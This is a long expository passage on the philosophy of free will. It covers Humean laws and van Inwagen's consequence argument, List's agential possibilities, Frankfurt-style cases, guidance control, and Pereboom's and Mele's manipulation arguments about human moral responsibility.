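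One of the people in the record is Fred, who at some point hasn't decided whether to have toast the next morning, though in fact he will. That fact about the future doesn't make him unable to skip breakfast, and van Inwagen agrees that such facts don't by themselves limit anyone's abilities. On the Humean view, a law is also just a fact about what happens everywhere and always, including Fred's having toast. Beebee and Mele conclude that a Humean has no reason to think the laws limit Fred either. If he had skipped breakfast, the past would have been the same and the laws slightly different.

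They also find it odd, from a Humean point of view, that Pat should have to wait until the end of the world, when she can learn the laws, to judge what Fred was able to do that evening. Nothing in the record that evening guaranteed that the old regularities would continue. Armstrong would disagree, because he thinks the necessitating relations existed from early on.

Lewis was a Humean about laws, but he didn't use this view in his reply to van Inwagen, where he took the judge's ability for granted. Beebee and Mele think the Humean view supplies the missing reason for that ability. But the view also implies too many abilities. If the laws don't limit Fred, he can skip breakfast, but he can also leap over Manchester Town Hall or move his arm faster than light.

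They accept this in a very thin sense of "can", in which Fred can do whatever the past and logic leave open. They then use an example to define a stronger sense. Rocky and another amateur inventor each build a miniature rocket to clear the Town Hall, and an expert who examines both concludes that only Rocky's can. An accident destroys both rockets before launch. The expert may still be right, because Rocky's rocket would have cleared the roof if launched, and the other would not. Similarly, Fred is able to raise his arm in the stronger sense if he can, in the thin sense, decide to raise it, and would raise it if he decided to. He isn't able to move it faster than light, since he would fail if he tried.

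This definition separates ordinary acts from superhuman ones, but it also counts Lehrer's man, who can't bring himself to take a red sweet, as able to take one. The past and logic don't rule out his deciding to take one, and if he decided to, he would. Beebee and Mele leave open whether their stronger ability is enough for acting freely, and this case suggests that it isn't.

They also point out a problem that other compatibilists don't have. Barney decides to steal his neighbour's cake, but in another world with exactly the same past, he decides to go bowling. His character, reasons and deliberation were the same in both worlds, so they can't explain the difference, and it looks like luck. Libertarians face this objection too. A Humean could say that the two worlds have different laws, but if the laws differ partly because Barney decided differently, they can't explain why he did.

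### Whether a summary can be up to anyone

In *Are we free to make the laws?*, Loew and Hüttemann (2022) reject the argument from Fred's toast, though they agree with its conclusion. They imagine Fred in a taxi to the airport, where only one flight will get him to his conference on time. The airline is going to cancel that flight, though nothing yet determines that it will. Fred can't get to the conference on time because of this fact about the future. The fact limits him because it isn't up to him, whereas the toast is. A Humean therefore needs to show that the laws are up to us in the way the toast is up to Fred.

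They also see nothing odd in Fred's abilities depending on the distant future. Lewis held that whether a vase is fragile depends on the laws, and hence on events that haven't happened yet. A Humean who accepts this can also accept that people's abilities depend on future events.

Their own argument begins with an election. If it was up to you whether to vote for a candidate and she won by one vote, then it was also up to you whether she won, but if she won by fifty, it wasn't. In general, if one fact is up to you, and a second fact holds partly because of the first and would lack a complete basis without it, then the second is up to you too.

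Suppose there is a law that whenever a situation of type S arises, you raise your hand a moment later. S arises three times in the history of the world, and you raise your hand each time. For a Humean, these events make the law true. If you had kept your hand down the second time and everything else had stayed the same, the law would be false. So if it is up to you whether you raise your hand the second time, it is up to you whether the law is true. Realistic laws are about particles, not hands, but keeping your hand down would require some particles to be in different places, so the argument still applies.

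Loew and Hüttemann show that, for a Humean, van Inwagen's premise about the laws already implies that determined actions are not up to us. A Humean compatibilist therefore has no reason to accept this premise. Loew and Hüttemann don't claim to have shown that any action is up to anyone.

It may still seem absurd to say that the laws are up to Fred. A law about electrons summarises what electrons do everywhere, including in every star, and nearly all of those events are over or out of anybody's reach. Fred's breakfast is a tiny part of what the laws summarise. The Humean can reply that a single exception is enough to falsify a universal generalisation. On this view, Fred could prevent something from being a law even though he couldn't make anything a law, just as one voter can defeat a motion that needs unanimous support but can't carry it alone. The reply to van Inwagen requires only that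 Fred have this power to prevent.

The objector can then give up the premise about laws and appeal only to what has happened so far, which certainly isn't up to Fred. In *So-Far Incompatibilism and the Consequence Argument*, Hetherington proposes a "so-far" consequence argument, which he thinks restores the force of the original against Beebee and Mele. But any argument from past regularities faces a difficulty, because they entail nothing about tomorrow's breakfast unless they continue. A Humean thinks they probably will continue, but denies that anything makes them do so.

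On the Humean view, the law that nobody travels faster than light only describes what happens, so it is hard to see how it could stop anyone. Many people find this view hard to believe, because it seems obvious that the law is the reason nobody can travel that fast. Loew and Hüttemann suggest that laws limit us because they are especially informative regularities, not because they are necessary. They admit that this may not be enough, but regard it as a problem for Humeans generally, whatever they think about free will.

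Barry Loewer, another Humean, relies on physics instead. He thinks Lewis was on the right track but had a defective account of counterfactuals (Loewer 2020, *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus*). The "Mentaculus" is a proposed best system with three parts: the dynamical laws, the claim that the universe began in a highly ordered state, and a probability distribution over the possible microscopic arrangements of that state. The present, described in ordinary terms, is compatible with a vast number of microscopic arrangements, some leading to one decision and some to another. So if the judge had decided on mercy, microscopic details of the past would have differed, but the laws need not have. Influence runs towards the future because the universe began in that highly ordered state.

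None of this would help Spinoza. Conway tried many rules before he found one that produced interesting patterns, and Armstrong thought nature's laws might also have been different. Spinoza derived laws from the natures of things and denied that they could have been different. Merlussi (2017), in *Laws of Nature and Free Will*, examines a modern theory that also bases laws on the natures of things, and concludes that on this theory the laws are not up to us in any sense. He finds room for free will on that theory only if the laws don't cover everything that happens. Spinoza insisted that they do, so on his view the judge's decision could not alter a law or fall outside the laws.

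### Patterns that avoid harm

Even if laws do govern, people may be mistaken in how they think about a determined future. In his 2003 book *Freedom Evolves*, Daniel Dennett used the Game of Life to argue that determinism doesn't make everything inevitable.

A five-cell pattern called a glider re-forms every four steps, one square further along a diagonal, so it seems to crawl across the grid even though no cell moves. People who study the game still talk about gliders, their directions and what they hit, because this lets them predict what will happen without checking every cell. A glider can wipe out a block, a stable square of four live cells. But an eater, made of seven live cells, can absorb a glider and return to its original shape a few steps later.

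Enthusiasts have even built working computers in the grid, so a pattern could in principle detect an approaching glider and respond to it. Dennett's argument is roughly this:

1. Some deterministic worlds contain things that avoid harm.
2. If something avoids a harm, that harm was avoidable.
3. "Inevitable" means unavoidable.
4. So in some deterministic worlds, not everything is inevitable.

An opponent will object that the pattern didn't really avoid anything, because given the starting arrangement, the glider was never going to destroy it. But when someone ducks a ball flying at her head, it may also be true that the ball was never going to hit her, and we still say that she avoided being hit. We mean that the ball would have hit her if she had stayed where she was.

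Dennett's argument answers fatalism well by showing how some things can be much better than others at escaping harm even though the whole future is settled. But it doesn't show that any of them could have done otherwise. The eater absorbs the glider and the block is destroyed, and neither outcome could have been different without a different starting pattern or rule. The judge didn't prevent the criminal's death, and we want to know whether he could have. Christian List thinks that even the judge had an alternative, in a stronger sense than Dennett usually claimed.

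### One macrostate, two futures

Many compatibilists understand "she can do otherwise" as a conditional or a disposition. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) thinks this makes free will too easy to have. A pianist who is disposed to play a Beethoven sonata perfectly may freeze at an audition. She keeps the general disposition, but she can do little to play better at that moment. List therefore requires that another action be possible for the agent in her actual situation. He denies that determinism rules this out, because possibilities depend on the level at which we describe the situation.

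In the Game of Life, for example, we can group four exact patterns, or microstates, by their number of live cells. Each number is a macrostate.

| Exact pattern now | Exact pattern next | Live cells now | Live cells next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three live cells forming a corner | Block | 3 | 4 |
| Three live cells far apart | Empty grid | 3 | 0 |
| Block | Block | 4 | 4 |
| Empty grid | Empty grid | 0 | 0 |

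In the corner pattern, each live cell has two live neighbours, so it survives. The dead cell inside the corner has three, so it comes to life. Scattered cells have no live neighbours, so they all die. Every exact pattern has just one successor, but the macrostate "three live cells" can be followed by either four live cells or none.

More formally, let f(m) be the microstate that follows m, and let σ(m) be the macrostate to which m belongs. Macrostate B can follow macrostate A if

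there is some m such that σ(m) = A and σ(f(m)) = B

A system can have exactly one f(m) for every m and still have several macrostates that can follow A. This only requires that different microstates can realise A and lead to different macrostates. Macrostates still depend on microstates, since the number of live cells can't differ unless the pattern does.

List thinks people are like this. A woman at a café counter is deciding between tea and coffee. Her state as an agent consists of her beliefs, her desires and her visible surroundings, and many arrangements of particles would realise exactly that state. Under deterministic laws, one arrangement leads to her ordering tea and another to her ordering coffee. Only one of these orders is physically possible given the actual arrangement, but her state as an agent allows both, so List calls both "agentially possible".

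In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List draws on the sciences of human behaviour to explain why her state as an agent is the one that counts. Suppose he asks one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station, and the next day asks another to take him to King's Cross. Both succeed. A description of the particles in the drivers and their cars would hardly reveal what the journeys have in common, but it is easy to explain if we treat the drivers as agents who understand a request and have a reason to carry it out. Economists, psychologists and historians explain behaviour in this way all the time, and List argues that such explanations presuppose that people have more than one option. He concludes that we should accept those options as real even though they don't appear in quantum mechanics, just as we do with unemployment.

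He calls the view "compatibilist libertarianism". It is libertarian because it requires indeterminism at the level of agents, and compatibilist because it allows determinism at the level of physics.

### Whether the old premises still apply

*No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) criticises List and two other philosophers, Scott Sehon and Ned Markosian, for seeming to avoid the consequence argument without saying which of its premises they reject. Suppose the grid's three live cells actually formed a corner. Given that pattern and Conway's rule, four live cells must come next. An empty grid could have come next only if the cells had been scattered instead. Similarly, the woman could have ordered coffee only if the particles had been arranged differently beforehand or had obeyed different laws.

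List replies that van Inwagen's argument makes a category mistake, because it applies "no one has a choice about" to facts of physics, where talk of choice doesn't belong. *No Easy Compatibilism* argues that such talk is coherent, since someone may well have a choice about whether there is an electron in a particle collider, for instance by pressing a button. The argument can also be made entirely at the physical level. If no one has a choice about where the particles are, and their positions determine that the woman orders tea, then no one has a choice about whether she orders tea.

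The criticism of Sehon is similar. Sehon explains actions by their goals, not their causes. For example, Jane goes to the café to meet her friend. In his view, determinism concerns only causes, so it doesn't compete with such explanations. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws still entail that Jane goes, and therefore allow only one such explanation of what she does.

In Markosian's view, when Imran passes the salt because Yasmin asked, earlier events cause his action, and so does Imran himself, as a person rather than a series of events. Markosian thinks this makes the action partly up to Imran. Perhaps it does in some sense, but if the past and the laws entail that Imran passes the salt, they also entail that he causes himself to pass it, so adding him as a cause gives him no more alternatives.

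The objection to List seems correct. His alternatives need a microscopically different past, so in effect he joins Perry and Dorr in rejecting the fixity of the past. But he can add that the woman's past as an agent is the same in both of her possible futures, with the same memories, wishes and menu. List could say that only this past has to stay fixed when we ask what she can do, because the sciences that deal with options never hold more than that fixed. *No Easy Compatibilism* says that compatibilists could make progress by giving a new reason of roughly this kind for rejecting the fixity of the past or the laws, but that List hasn't given one.

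Such a reason would have to deal with hidden physical facts that do remove options. A woman who has just lost the use of her legs through nerve damage, and hasn't noticed, may have the same beliefs, desires and surroundings as a healthy woman in the next chair, but she can't stand up. List can answer that the damage would defeat any intention to stand, so a good theory of her behaviour has to include it. The exact position of each particle is different, because it doesn't block any particular intention. This distinction is reasonable, but it brings List closer to the dispositional views he rejected, since the test is now what would happen if she tried to stand.

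### More than missing detail?

Someone who knows only that a grid contains three live cells can't tell what comes next, but someone who sees how the cells are arranged can. *No Easy Compatibilism* suggests that List's alternatives are possible only in the sense that psychology alone can't rule them out, and that they disappear once we know the rest. It compares them to two outcomes in a video game that seem open to the player, although the underlying code has already settled which will occur. A player who found this out would be right to think that she never had a real alternative. Spinoza would have agreed, since he wrote in the *Ethics* that we call things contingent only because our knowledge is defective.

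List answers that psychology and economics treat options as things the agent can choose between, not as gaps in a scientist's knowledge. He thinks reinterpreting options as such gaps would be more complicated and would revise those sciences more. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List adds that if an explanation is indispensable, this is evidence that what it refers to exists. Physicists believe in electromagnetism for the same reason.

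List can also point out that the possibilities he describes don't depend on what anyone knows. An observer who saw every cell would still agree that some patterns of three live cells lead to four and others to none. The question is whether this fact about the grid gives the corner pattern an alternative. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, agrees with List that free will requires a real possibility of doing otherwise, but takes this to mean that the actual world could unfold in more than one way given its actual past and laws. By that standard, the corner pattern has only one future, however we group it with others.

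The comparison with unemployment doesn't settle the matter in List's favour, because something can be real at a higher level without more than one outcome being possible there. Unemployment is real, but the physical facts together fix the unemployment rate. Economists need to describe a shopper as having options, but these could be just the options that her circumstances and abilities leave her, ignoring the exact state of her brain. Economists' success doesn't show that she could have chosen differently with her brain exactly as it was, and List doesn't say that she could.

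Instead, he denies that people ordinarily mean this when they say that someone had a choice. He may be right about ordinary speech, since hardly anyone thinks about particles when asking whether a friend could have ordered coffee. Incompatibilists answer that people haven't thought about determinism either, and that if they did, many would no longer say the friend had a choice.

Unlike many compatibilist theories, List's position could turn out to be false if psychologists discovered that a person's beliefs, desires and circumstances always allow only one action. There would then be no agential alternatives, and List accepts that this would threaten his case for free will. Spinoza thought something like this was true, since he held that thought has laws as strict as those of bodies and that mind and body are one thing. If he was right, the woman's state of mind at the counter would belong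 to just one arrangement of particles, and only one order could follow from it.

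## Black's unused device: does responsibility need alternatives?

The dispute about the judge matters largely because most people think nobody deserves blame for what they couldn't avoid. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt stated this as a principle: a person is morally responsible for an action only if he or she could have done otherwise. Compatibilists and incompatibilists both accepted the principle at the time and disagreed about whether a determined agent could meet it, but Frankfurt argued that it is false. If he is right, a compatibilist can accept van Inwagen's argument about the judge and still blame the judge for the criminal's death.

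### Black and Jones

Frankfurt begins with threats. Suppose Jones has decided to do something, and someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that. If he panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, we excuse him. But if he acts only on the reasons he already had, we don't excuse him, even though the threat would have moved him if he had decided differently. Frankfurt concludes that coercion excuses people because of what moves them to act, not because it removes their alternatives.

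An opponent can say that Jones did have an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. So Frankfurt changes the example. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to intervene unnecessarily. He watches while Jones makes up his mind, and if Jones is about to decide on something else, Black will force the decision he wants. He might use a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain. Frankfurt leaves the method open so that readers can choose whatever they think would leave Jones no alternative. A machine could also take Black's place. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

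In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), Jones shoots Smith. He couldn't have avoided it, yet he seems just as guilty as he would have been without Black. Jones would then have done the same thing for the same reasons. Frankfurt infers that Jones's responsibility depends on how the action actually came about, and that his lack of alternatives is irrelevant because it doesn't help to explain what he did.

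Frankfurt then looks for a better principle. One candidate excuses people who acted because they could not have done otherwise. He notes that if determinism removes alternatives, this would excuse everyone in a deterministic world, but he rejects it for another reason. He says that when we accept "I had to do it" as an excuse, we take the person to mean that he did it only because he had to, and not because he really wanted to. Frankfurt therefore proposes to excuse people who acted *only* because they could not have done otherwise. On this principle, someone whose action was determined may still be responsible if he did what he really wanted.

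The story of Black doesn't support that last step. Black removes Jones's alternatives without contributing to what Jones does, whereas in a deterministic world the past and the laws would remove his alternatives and also contribute to what he does. Fischer showed in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that an incompatibilist can accept Frankfurt's point about alternatives and still say that determinism threatens responsibility, because it prevents people from being the ultimate sources of their actions.

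### What Jones could still have done

Black needs some way of knowing what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face has always twitched just before he chose one option and never before he chose the other. But Jones's face could then have behaved differently, so an alternative remains. The philosopher William Rowe thinks an agent in this position also has a more interesting alternative, the power not to cause his own decision, even if someone else would then cause it for him.

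Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, replies that such alternatives are too slight to matter. He asks us to imagine an agent who isn't responsible because he has no alternatives at all. He then supposes that the agent could have blushed involuntarily, and that the blush would have triggered a device that made him do much the same thing. Fischer argues that it would be very odd if the chance of a blush made the agent responsible, and compares this to getting gold from straw.

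That argument rules out the blush, but Rowe's alternative is harder to dismiss. If Jones had not made the decision himself, Black would have been the one to blame for Smith's death, and Frankfurt grants that it was in a way up to Jones whether he acted on his own. But Jones has never heard of Black, so he couldn't have chosen not to act on his own as a way of avoiding blame. It is therefore at least doubtful that his guilt depends on having had that alternative.

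Some compatibilists defend the principle by insisting that Jones could have done otherwise in the ordinary sense. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, Vihvelin calls Frankfurt's strategy a bad one. On her dispositional theory, she thinks Jones keeps his abilities just as a fragile glass stays fragile in its packing, since Black would interfere only if Jones began to use his ability to do otherwise. Kaiserman's *Alternative possibilities in context* examines a related defence, which holds that "could have acted otherwise" changes its meaning with context, so Jones may lack one ability but have the one that responsibility requires. Kaiserman finds this defence promising at first but argues that it fails.

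### The dilemma about the early sign

The best-known objection to Frankfurt comes from Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet. Cain (2014) presents Widerker's version in *The Kane-Widerker Objection to Frankfurt Examples*. In this version, Black will leave Jones alone if Jones blushes at time t₁. Jones blushes, and at t₂ he decides on his own to kill Smith. Either the blush showed that conditions sufficient for this decision were already in place, or it didn't.

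- If it did, something had determined the decision by t₁. An incompatibilist will deny that Jones is responsible for it, and Frankfurt can't simply assume that he is.
- If it didn't, Jones could have blushed and then decided to spare Smith, with Black looking on. So he had an alternative after all.

Kane argues that if nothing settles Jones's choice until he makes it, Black can't know in advance whether to step in. If Black waits to see what Jones chooses, he is too late to prevent it. If he acts early, Jones has no alternative, but then Black is responsible for the choice.

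The objection is weaker against some incompatibilists than others. Those who think determined agents aren't responsible because they lack alternatives can't use that belief to defend the principle, since the belief depends on it. An incompatibilist who instead thinks determined agents aren't responsible because they aren't the ultimate sources of their actions can reject the example without arguing in a circle, but then has little need for the principle.

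Cain argues that Kane hasn't shown that Black's task is impossible. He imagines an atom that moves at random, except that it can't jump between places without passing through the points between them. A controller wants it to be at point P at time t. The controller will leave the atom alone as long as it is within a tenth of a metre of P during the last tenth of a second before t, within a hundredth of a metre during the last hundredth of a second, and so on without end. If the atom strays outside these limits, the controller still has time to push it back. If it never does, it must arrive at P, because its position at t is the limit of its earlier positions. Yet at every moment before t, the atom's position at t was still undetermined.

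All the earlier moments together fix where the atom ends up. Cain thinks libertarians don't normally ask for more openness than the atom has, though some may now wish to. Nobody knows whether a decision could approach its outcome gradually in this way.

### Bob and the second process

Alfred Mele and David Robb tried to escape the dilemma by doing without a sign. In *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998), they describe Bob, who is thinking about stealing Ann's car. His deliberation is indeterministic and could end either way. Without his knowledge, Black has started a second, deterministic process in Bob's brain that will make him decide at t₂ to steal the car unless he makes that decision by himself at exactly that moment. Bob does make it by himself, so the second process has no effect. Black never has to predict anything, and Bob couldn't have failed to decide on the theft at t₂.

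Ginet and Palmer (2010), in *On Mele and Robb's Indeterministic Frankfurt-Style Case*, reply that the example lacks some of the features it needs and faces the original dilemma again. It is hard to say what happens at t₂. The second process must stay active until that moment to guarantee the decision, but something must then stop it from also causing the decision. Mele and Robb stipulate that Bob's own deliberation, not the second process, causes the decision when the two coincide.

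They also suppose that the second process disables the parts of Bob's brain he would need to make any other decision. Derk Pereboom compares this to an atom that could swerve at random but is falling through a tube that fits it exactly, so it isn't clear that its path is still undetermined. Carlos Moya adds that Bob would now decide to steal the car even if he learned that its alarm system would almost certainly kill him. Someone whose deliberation can't respond to that fact may not be responsible for the resulting decision.

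Pereboom's own example seems more successful. Joe is tempted to claim an illegal tax deduction. He will refrain only if he first attends more closely to the moral reasons against it, which he can do whenever he likes, though he might still cheat. A neuroscientist has secretly given him a device that would make him cheat if he ever became that attentive. Joe never does, and he cheats on his own. No early sign shows that his decision is already settled, so Widerker's dilemma doesn't arise in the same form. Defenders of the principle point out that Joe could have been more attentive. That was a real, voluntary alternative, but it would not in itself have been a decision to pay his taxes, and the device would then have made him commit the same fraud.

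Philosophers still disagree about whether any of these examples refutes the principle. But the examples make it hard to believe that an unused device could excuse a murder when Jones doesn't know about it and it doesn't affect what he does.

### Guidance control

If responsibility depends on how an action was produced, a compatibilist has to say which ways of producing it are good enough for responsibility. Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the most influential answer in 1998. They distinguish regulative control, which includes access to alternatives, from guidance control, which doesn't. Jones lacks regulative control over the shooting, because Black would have stepped in, but he still has guidance control. They think responsibility requires only guidance control, and that determinism leaves it intact even if it rules out every alternative. Fischer calls this position semicompatibilism.

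An agent has guidance control of an action if the action comes from a mechanism that is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation. We test this process rather than the whole person because, with Black nearby, Jones would shoot Smith whatever reasons he had. So we keep the process that actually operated, leave Black out, and ask what action it would produce if the reasons were different.

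Fischer and Ravizza, in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, started from a weaker requirement that in at least one possible situation, the process would lead the agent to recognise a good reason to act differently and to act on it. People whose responses make no sense can meet this requirement. For example, a man who would give up a concert if the ticket cost $1,000, but would pay $2,000, hasn't understood why the price matters. Moderate responsiveness therefore requires the reasons that the agent would recognise to form an intelligible pattern, but it still requires only one possible situation in which he would act on such a reason.

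The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the theory with the musician Frank Zappa, who is playing the banjo. Jerry Garcia, cast as a benevolent demon, would make him play if he showed any sign of stopping, but never has to. If Jimi Hendrix had come in and asked Zappa to play the guitar instead, and Garcia had not been there to intervene, Zappa would have seen this as a good reason to switch and picked up the guitar. The deliberation that actually led him to play the banjo is therefore responsive to reasons. If it is also his own, he has guidance control, even though he couldn't have stopped playing.

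Benedictus, by contrast, compulsively checks his front door. He knows that one more check will make him miss his train and therefore his daughter's wedding. He recognises both as excellent reasons to leave, but he checks the door again. If the compulsion would have made him do so whatever was at stake, it isn't responsive to reasons in the way the theory requires, so he doesn't have guidance control of the checking. We can tell him apart from Zappa without knowing whether determinism is true.

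But suppose Benedictus would leave the door alone if the house were on fire. The theory requires only one such situation, so he now seems responsible for all his checking. Mele raised this problem using the example of an agoraphobic man who would leave his house only to escape a fire. Fischer and Ravizza can answer that mortal fear would trigger a different process, so what Benedictus would do in a fire is not evidence about the usual one. This may be right, but they have no general rule for deciding when two processes count as the same, and whether Benedictus is responsible depends on that.

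The process must also be the agent's own. Fischer says that people make it their own by taking responsibility for it, usually as they grow up. A child learns that her choices affect the world, and comes to see herself as a fair target for praise and blame because of them. This condition is meant to exclude processes that someone else has implanted, but critics doubt that it does. It also has the awkward consequence that a person brought up on Spinoza, who never came to think of herself as a fair target for blame, would not be responsible for anything, however well she responded to reasons.

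### Whether Henry should have fed the cat

Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, defends the connection between blame and alternatives, but he thinks Frankfurt's version of the principle is false for a reason unrelated to Black. In his example, an ambulance driver who has taken methamphetamine forgets the address and goes to the wrong house, and the patient dies. By then the driver was unable to remember where to go, but he is still to blame because he took the drug voluntarily. Van Inwagen therefore defends the looser claim that people are responsible for what they have done only if they were able to act otherwise on *some* occasion.

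Suppose Henry has promised to feed van Inwagen's cat but goes to stay with the US president at Camp David instead, and the cat starves. Van Inwagen assumes that if this is Henry's fault, Henry should have done something that he didn't do. Van Inwagen then uses two premises about advice.

1. If a person is choosing between X and Y and ought to do X, then "You ought to do X" is the right answer when he asks which he ought to do.
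2. "You ought to do X" is the right answer only if he is able to do X.

If Henry should have fed the cat, the right advice was to feed it, so he was able to feed it. If nobody has ever been able to act otherwise, then nobody has ever failed to do something they should have done, and nothing has ever been anyone's fault. Van Inwagen accepts that this would include the Holocaust and the Atlantic slave trade.

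Van Inwagen tests the argument on a case like Frankfurt's. Nellie, a neurosurgeon, wants Henry to go to Camp David and will reverse his decision if he decides to stay. He decides to go, and she does nothing. Van Inwagen says that an adviser who knew about Nellie could not correctly tell Henry to stay and feed the cat, because Henry is unable to do it. So it is false that Henry should have stayed.

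The second premise is plausible for advice, since it is pointless to recommend what someone can't do. But a critic can deny that the same holds for blame, because advice helps people choose among their options, while blame responds to what they did and why. Henry broke his promise for the sake of a holiday and knew nothing of Nellie, so his conduct looks just as bad with her in the story as without her. A critic who is surer of this than of van Inwagen's assumption about fault can reject the assumption and say that Henry is to blame for leaving the cat to starve, even though he couldn't have stayed.

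Henry also had one alternative, because Nellie would have acted only after he decided to stay. He could have made that decision, which was the right one, even though she would then have reversed it. Van Inwagen can therefore still fault Henry, but it is less clear that he can blame Henry for the cat's death, since the cat would have starved anyway.

Many compatibilists can accept the whole argument, because they think determined people are often able to do otherwise. It threatens only those who, like Fischer, think people can be blameworthy without being able to do otherwise. It also applies only to blame, so it leaves open whether people can deserve praise for what they couldn't avoid doing.

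### Luther's refusal

Luther's supposed words, "Here I stand; I can do no other", raise the question of whether responsibility needs alternatives without involving any secret device. Dennett used them to argue that a free act needs no alternative. He pointed out in 1984 that Luther was taking full responsibility, not asking to be excused. Dennett also said that nobody could get him to torture an innocent person for a thousand dollars, and he didn't think this made his refusal any less free.

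The case differs from Frankfurt's because Luther's convictions both ruled out recanting and moved him to refuse. It tests the step that Black's story left unsupported. By Frankfurt's revised principle, Luther is responsible because he did what he really wanted to do, not only what he had to. Susan Wolf's theory gives the same result for a different reason. She thinks people need alternatives to deserve blame but not praise, because being able to act against good reasons does not make anyone freer. On her view, Luther's admirers can praise him whether or not he could have recanted, but his accusers have to show that he could have.

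List's rival reading, that Luther could have recanted but wasn't prepared to, fits how people usually talk. Someone who says "I can't let my sister down" normally means that she won't consider it. But List's own theory is stricter. It counts recanting as possible only if a person with exactly Luther's beliefs and desires, in his situation, might have done it. Perhaps such a person might have, since others with firm convictions have recanted when they faced the stake. But if Luther's resolve was so complete that nobody in his state of mind would ever have given way, List would have to say that Luther had no alternative and so didn't refuse of his own free will.

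Kane offers incompatibilists another way to hold Luther responsible. He doesn't require every free act to have an alternative at the time, as long as the agent's responsibility traces back to earlier choices that could have gone either way. Luther may have been unable to recant in 1521 because of what he had freely chosen earlier, much as van Inwagen's driver couldn't find the house because of what he had freely taken. But if determinism is true, Kane would say that those earlier choices couldn't have gone differently either.

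## Professor Plum: is being determined like being manipulated?

Unlike Black's unused device, the past and the laws would help produce whatever a determined person decides. A compatibilist who blames Jones must therefore also show that people can deserve blame for decisions that such causes produce. The sceptic Derk Pereboom argues that people can't, by comparing these causes with a team of neuroscientists. His conclusion concerns basic desert, which means deserving blame or praise simply for what one did, regardless of any good the blame or praise might do.

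### The four cases

In each of Pereboom's cases, Professor Plum decides to kill a woman named White for his own advantage, and does. Gregg Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* explains that Plum meets the conditions for responsibility that leading compatibilists have proposed. The decision is in character, because Plum often puts selfish reasons first, and his desire to kill isn't irresistible. He also wants this desire to move him, which satisfies an early theory of Frankfurt's. His deliberation responds to reasons, since he would have spared White if he had expected worse consequences for himself. He can act on moral reasons too, and usually does when the selfish ones are weak.

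The cases differ only in why he reasons so selfishly about White.

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts to deliberate, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. Without this he would have spared her.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and to reach this decision in these circumstances.
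3. Plum's community trained him to be selfish before he was old enough to resist, and the training determines his decision.
4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true. The past and the laws of nature determine his decision.

In an earlier version, published in 2001, the neuroscientists controlled Plum from moment to moment. Critics replied that someone controlled this way is hardly an agent, so we can't infer anything about ordinary people from his innocence. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom explains that the example must preserve Plum's agency and still make him seem blameless. He therefore prefers a single press of the button, which he compares to bad news or a disgusting smell, because these can make people behave worse while leaving them agents.

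The argument is as follows.

1. Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button.
2. If they programme him decades earlier instead, the longer delay makes no difference to his responsibility.
3. An upbringing that he couldn't resist is no different, in this respect, from programming.
4. Ordinary causes that determine his decision are no different from such an upbringing.
5. So Plum isn't responsible when ordinary causes determine his decision.

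If that is right, the compatibilist conditions aren't enough for responsibility, because Plum meets all of them. Pereboom adds that the best explanation of Plum's innocence in every case is that factors beyond his control determine what he decides. This would excuse everyone in a deterministic world.

Premise 4 may seem the weakest, since nobody arranges the ordinary causes of Plum's decision. Pereboom replies that Plum would still seem blameless if we replaced the neuroscientists with a machine that came together by chance.

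### Diana and the zygote

Alfred Mele's story needs only one comparison. Cova quotes it at length in *It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start*. A goddess named Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and all its laws, and uses this knowledge to work out how to assemble a zygote, or fertilised egg, that will grow into a man who brings the event about. She puts it in a woman named Mary, and it becomes Ernie. He grows up mentally healthy, with excellent self-control. Thirty years later he thinks rationally about what to do, judges a certain act to be best, and does it, which brings about the event Diana wanted.

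Mele's zygote argument has two premises. The first is that Ernie isn't responsible for anything he does, because of the way Diana produced his zygote. The second is that the way his zygote came to exist isn't relevantly different from the way any zygote does in a deterministic universe. It follows that nobody in such a universe is responsible for anything they do.

Diana never interferes with Ernie's brain, so a critic can't say that she damaged his deliberation or replaced his values. This makes Ernie more like an ordinary person than Plum is, but it also makes his innocence less obvious. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer imagines that Ernie's parents, John and Mary, conceive him in the usual way but with a plan as specific as Diana's for what he will do in thirty years. Fischer thinks their plan is irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible.

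### Looking for a difference

Philosophers who give a "soft-line" reply to these arguments accept that the manipulated agent isn't responsible but argue that there is a relevant difference between that agent and an ordinary determined one. According to De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, most such replies appeal either to the way manipulation bypasses the victim's capacities or to the manipulator's role.

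Bypassing gives a good account of another of Mele's characters, Sally, one of the kindest people on earth. While she sleeps, psychologists erase her values and implant those of Chuck, a murderer who enjoys killing. She wakes up surprised that she wants to kill her neighbour George, but she considers the idea, finds that it fits her values, and kills him that afternoon. Chuck had deliberately trained himself to be wholehearted about cruelty, whereas Sally had no chance to assess her new values before they replaced her own. That seems a good reason to blame Chuck and not Sally, although they now share the same values. But bypassing doesn't help with Ernie, because he had no capacities for Diana to bypass.

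A compatibilist might say instead that Sally and Ernie are innocent because someone else planned what they would do. But this explanation doesn't apply to Natalie, who was as sweet as Sally until a freak electromagnetic storm changed her in the same way overnight. She also kills her neighbour. If Sally is innocent, Natalie surely is too, even though nobody planned what she would do.

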